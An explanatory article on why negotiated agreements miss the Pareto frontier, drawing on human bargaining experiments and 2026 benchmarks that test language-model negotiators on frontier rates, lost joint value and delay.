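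Frontier rates from different tasks aren't comparable, because some frontiers are much easier to reach by chance. With reservation values of 60 and 50, 14 offers are acceptable to both Nelson and Amstore, and eight of those are efficient, so drawing one of the 14 at random would give them a 57% chance of an efficient deal. In one set of tests with five issues of five levels each, the same random draw succeeds 1.1% of the time. A frontier rate of 10% would be far below chance in the first task but about nine times the chance rate in the second.

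### Experiments with people

Kersten and Noronha begin their paper with evidence that negotiators usually reach inefficient agreements. They report that only 10% of 90 pairs reached an efficient compromise, and credit the figure to *Knowledge Matters*, a 1995 Carnegie Mellon paper by Weingart, Hyder and Prietula about how descriptions of tactics affect negotiators' behaviour and results. They also cite a study of six professionals, some of them experienced negotiators, who reached inefficient compromises more often than not. Kersten and Noronha don't report how many of the possible deals in either task were efficient, so the 10% doesn't show whether the pairs did better than chance.

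*The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995) reports the scores from an experiment in Helsinki in which 20 pairs of business students negotiated as labour and management. The pairs had to settle the hourly wage, extra vacation days, job security and fringe benefits. Each issue had five levels, giving 625 possible packages. Each student had a private table of points and earned extra course credit for a good result.

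The experimenter gave each pair four proposals, each better for both sides than the one before. The fourth was efficient. For 12 of the pairs, it was worth 103 points to each side, and for the other eight, it gave one side about twice as many points as the other. The pairs could accept the fourth proposal or continue on their own.

Three pairs accepted the fourth proposal immediately. The other 17 kept negotiating, and four of them eventually accepted it. The remaining 13 agreed to different deals, nine of which were dominated.

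Korhonen and colleagues have too few data to support their conclusion that a pair negotiating without help has less than an even chance of an efficient deal. They report a 4.6% probability of a result like theirs if the chance were even, but that is the probability of ten or more dominated deals out of 13. The correct figure, for nine or more, is 13%.

The losses were also small on average. The 20 pairs reached deals worth an average of 199 points combined, 4% below the maximum of 207. One pair missed the frontier by one point, with a deal worth 111 and 92 when 111 and 93 was available. The worst deal, worth 42 and 116, was 24% below the maximum. Eleven of the 20 deals were efficient, but seven of those were the experimenter's proposal.

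Efficiency is harder to judge when people bring their own preferences. In a second experiment by the same researchers, 21 pairs of students in New Mexico negotiated the terms of a temporary job in Europe without assigned points. A computer estimated their preferences from 16 multiple-choice questions. Four deals were clearly inefficient, and the researchers couldn't classify the other 17.

One reason people miss joint gains is that they expect conflict where there is none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the incompatibility bias in *Mind or Message?* and credit the finding to 1990 work by the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie. Suppose Nelson and Amstore both wanted the work to start in spring. If each assumed the other preferred autumn, they might compromise on summer, which would be worse for both.

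Exchanging information seems to help. In a study of buyers' and sellers' tactics, Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990) found that pairs who shared more information tended to reach more efficient agreements. The amount of information a party gave did not affect its share of the outcome, though negotiators often fear that openness will hurt them. About 40% of the offers were systematic concessions, but making more of them was unrelated to efficiency. This fits the distinction between how much a party concedes and which issues it concedes on, since a party can concede steadily on the wrong issues.

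### Why people turn down better deals

People sometimes refuse an improvement to their agreement even when they are shown one. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports data that Cray and Kersten gathered with Inspire, a negotiation support system. The system recorded each party's preferences before the talks and, if the agreement was inefficient, showed the parties deals that were better for both. By the recorded preferences, 60.2% of the agreements were inefficient, but only 20.8% of the negotiators were willing to pursue an improvement. Because a new deal needs both parties' consent, if willingness were independent within each pair, both would agree in about 4% of cases.

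In all 13 cases where a Helsinki pair left the fourth proposal, one side ended up with more than the proposal would have given it. The gain was sometimes large, as when a pair moved from 126 and 62 to 107 and 100. These students were bargaining over how much each side got, and most of them lost some efficiency in doing so.

Distrust may also play a part. In the New Mexico experiment, ten of the 12 students who received a neutral series of proposals thought it was biased. Someone who suspects the mediator of bias has reason to doubt that a new proposal is an improvement.

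Kersten and Noronha argue that refusing a more efficient agreement can be rational. In their union and management case, an analyst finds two packages that both sides score higher than the contract they have already signed. The management team objects that its trade-off rate between widgets and salary was only an average of its members' views. It agrees that one of the packages is clearly better than the signed contract, but can't choose between the two. The union's discussion goes much the same way, and the signed contract stands.

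They also point out that reopening talks could endanger what the parties have already gained, and that executives may have better uses for their time. They suggest that students in another experiment refused efficient alternatives because the students had finished the exercise and saw no reason to continue.

A further explanation is that the talks themselves change what people want. According to *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, a party compares a new proposal with its current reference point and marks the proposal down if it is worse on any issue. Suppose Nelson and Amstore have signed offer 44 and now count every loss from it double:

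| Change from offer 44 to offer 39 | Nelson, original scores | Nelson, losses doubled | Amstore, original scores | Amstore, losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price from 11.5 to 11 | −15 | −30 | +20 | +20 |
| Design from improved to basic | +20 | +20 | −10 | −20 |
| Time from 21 to 23 days | +7 | +7 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | +12 | −3 | +7 | −6 |

Both would now refuse an offer that they both originally scored higher. Nelson would refuse all six offers that dominate offer 44, because they all lower the price.

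Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on why the parties refused. Kersten and Noronha accept that rational parties would always reach efficient agreements if their scores included everything they cared about. This makes their defence hard to test, because any refusal could be attributed to a concern that nobody measured.

The specific reasons for refusing are easier to check. If parties refuse because they fear losing the deal they have, they should refuse much less often in a post-settlement settlement, where that deal is safe. If they refuse because they want to save time, they should accept once the gain is large enough. Counting losses double is a good reason to refuse only if the feeling of loss lasts. If Nelson would stop minding the lower price within a week, refusing would mean giving up 12 points to avoid a brief disappointment.

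Students bargaining with assigned points have no stake in the wages or vacation days themselves, so their main concern that the points don't measure is probably finishing the exercise. That concern can justify a student's refusal, but we can infer little from it about a firm with real money at stake.

Researchers also disagree about what to do when people refuse to improve a compromise. Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, reply to a letter in which Korhonen and three co-authors had observed that people often do this. They recommend a support system that guides users through a sound process and shows them their inconsistencies, instead of one that supplies solutions or promotes improvements. This would help if the original scores were wrong, but if the scores were right and the parties were only impatient, it would add work without improving the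 deal.

### Language models and a known frontier

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can find joint gains, using 40 scenarios they created in which the frontier is known exactly. Each scenario is about a job offer or a supplier contract and has five issues with five possible levels each. Both sides want the same level on one issue and opposite levels on another that matters equally to both. They can gain by trading concessions on two issues that they weight differently, and the last issue matters little to either. A party refuses any deal worth less than 30% of its maximum.

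Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, with the roles swapped and with two sets of instructions about honesty. Li and colleagues compared the results with a deal drawn at random from all the packages that both sides would accept:

| Measure | Models | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 96.2% | not applicable |
| Deals on the frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
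| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level on the shared issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The 0.7% is one of the 154 deals. Negotiated deals kept about 4 percentage points more of the joint value than the random draw did. On the other two measures, the difference between the models and the random draw was within the margin of error.

A deal that misses the best level on the shared issue is inefficient, because correcting that level helps both parties and requires no trade. This made 76.6% of the deals inefficient. Almost all the others were inefficient because of their terms on the remaining issues.

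Dishonesty wasn't the main cause of the inefficiency. The models lost 19.5% of the joint value when told to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when allowed to misrepresent them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to a model and asked it about the parties' preferences. When it read from one negotiator's perspective, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the shared issue as shared only 36.9% of the time.

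The model then read the transcript as an outsider with its own issue weights. It correctly named a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its weights matched that party's, but only 51.6% of the time when they were opposite, even though the transcript was the same. The model was partly projecting its own priorities onto the party it was judging. Rewriting the party's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points.

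Projection can hide the trades that create joint gains. If Nelson assumed that Amstore shared his weights, he would think that Amstore lost 20 points by giving up the improved design, as many as he gained. He would never propose offer 39 because he would think it was 5.9 points worse for Amstore than offer 44, when it is actually 7 points better.

Pairs that estimated their partners' preferences more accurately reached only slightly better deals. The more accurate half of the pairs lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. Telling models the partner's priorities also made little difference in the car-purchase tests by Cosentino and colleagues.

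Li and colleagues don't name the two model families, so readers can't tell how recent or capable the models were. A single model answered all the questions about preferences, and another might project less.

### Markets with a price

When both parties value money at the same constant rate, researchers can define the frontier more simply. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this for AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which models buy and sell goods, meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The models see product images and negotiate price together with terms such as delivery time or lease length.

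Suppose a landlord gains $50 from each extra month of a lease and the tenant loses $20. Each extra month adds $30 to their combined value, so the longest lease is best for the pair. If the maximum is 12 months and they settle on nine, they waste $90. They can divide the gain through the rent, which only moves value from one side to the other, so every efficient contract has the same total value.

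Liu and colleagues count a deal as efficient if it reaches at least 95% of this total. The margin makes their test more lenient than a strict frontier test. But for Nelson and Amstore, whose price doesn't work this way, their test would accept only 12 of the 31 efficient offers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest frontier rate, 21.2%, and GPT-5.4 reached 14.5%. However, many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided. When a deal also had to divide the value fairly evenly to count, the rates fell to 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, and no model exceeded 8.9%.

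The ranking changes with the measure. Here is how all five models did across the 160 tasks, with failed talks and deals that left one party worse off than no deal counted as zero:

| Model | Ran out of time | Average rounds | Share of possible joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 3.2 | 35% |
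| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 29% |

Gemini created the most value on average, although Claude reached the Pareto frontier more often. When only agreed contracts are counted, Gemini averaged 67% of the possible value and InternVL3 averaged 57%. Timeouts were too rare to explain InternVL3's drop from 57% to 29%, so it probably signed many contracts that were worse for one side than no deal.

Bad contract terms cause only some of these losses. Three-quarters of the tasks have several buyers or sellers, and Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the best contract that any buyer and seller could have signed. A buyer who chose the second-best seller would therefore fall short even with perfect terms. The models did worse in these markets than in one-to-one talks, averaging 30.7 out of 100 against 36.4 on a score that rewards large, evenly divided and quick deals.

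Before each message, the agents wrote private notes estimating the partner's limit and tactics. Without the notes, Qwen's score fell by 3.5 points in one-to-one talks and 5.7 points in larger markets. Simulating the partner's replies before choosing an offer added only 1.4 points in a smaller test. Liu and colleagues argue that these simulations can only be as good as the model's guesses about what the partner wants.

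### A Bayesian benchmark

Language models look much more efficient in a supply-chain test from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They negotiate an order quantity and a total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40.

Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party acts in its own best interest given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. Trade is always worthwhile in this game, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't prevent an efficient equilibrium. The program covered 9,840 negotiations and nine models, with three from each of three companies:

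- OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini
- Google: Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash
- Alibaba: Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B

The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against itself. The table groups the models in the order listed for each company, from flagship to oldest:

| Negotiators | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after delay | Loss-making deals |
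|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Oldest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The high efficiency reflects the task as much as the models. The payment only divides the value, so the total value depends only on the quantity, and with these prices the best quantity is the average demand. Mistakes in the quantity also lose little value. High-demand buyers ordered about 7% too little on average, and an order of 74 units instead of 80 still produces 98% of the possible value. Such an order is still off the frontier, because both sides could gain from a larger order with a suitable payment.

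The loss from delay depends on how impatient the parties are. Liang and Xu told each model how much a party's payoff shrank per round, from 10% in the mildest case to 60% in the harshest. Across the four combinations they tried, models lost between 25% and 39% of the possible value (the paper's abstract gives 21–34%). Real exchanges between models take seconds, so these figures show how large the loss from extra rounds could become, not how much a typical firm loses.

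The seller's first offer was one cause of delay. Sellers who opened the bargaining proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two demand levels. That quantity is wrong for both kinds of buyer, so the parties needed further rounds to correct it.

The loss-making deals came mostly from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason step by step before answering. In 79% of these deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Both parties had instructions to reject such contracts, and a simple automatic profit check would have caught them.

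A high agreement rate can hide this kind of failure. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate while one secretly tried to prevent a deal. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but 67.8% of those agreements included a party that had accepted less than its own minimum. With reasoning on, the agreement rate was 95.5%, and the share of such agreements fell to 14.7%.

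The most capable models named in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from February and March 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the rates don't show what current models can do. In Liang and Xu's tests, the flagship models chose better terms than the older ones but took longer to agree, so they were no more efficient after accounting for losses from delay.
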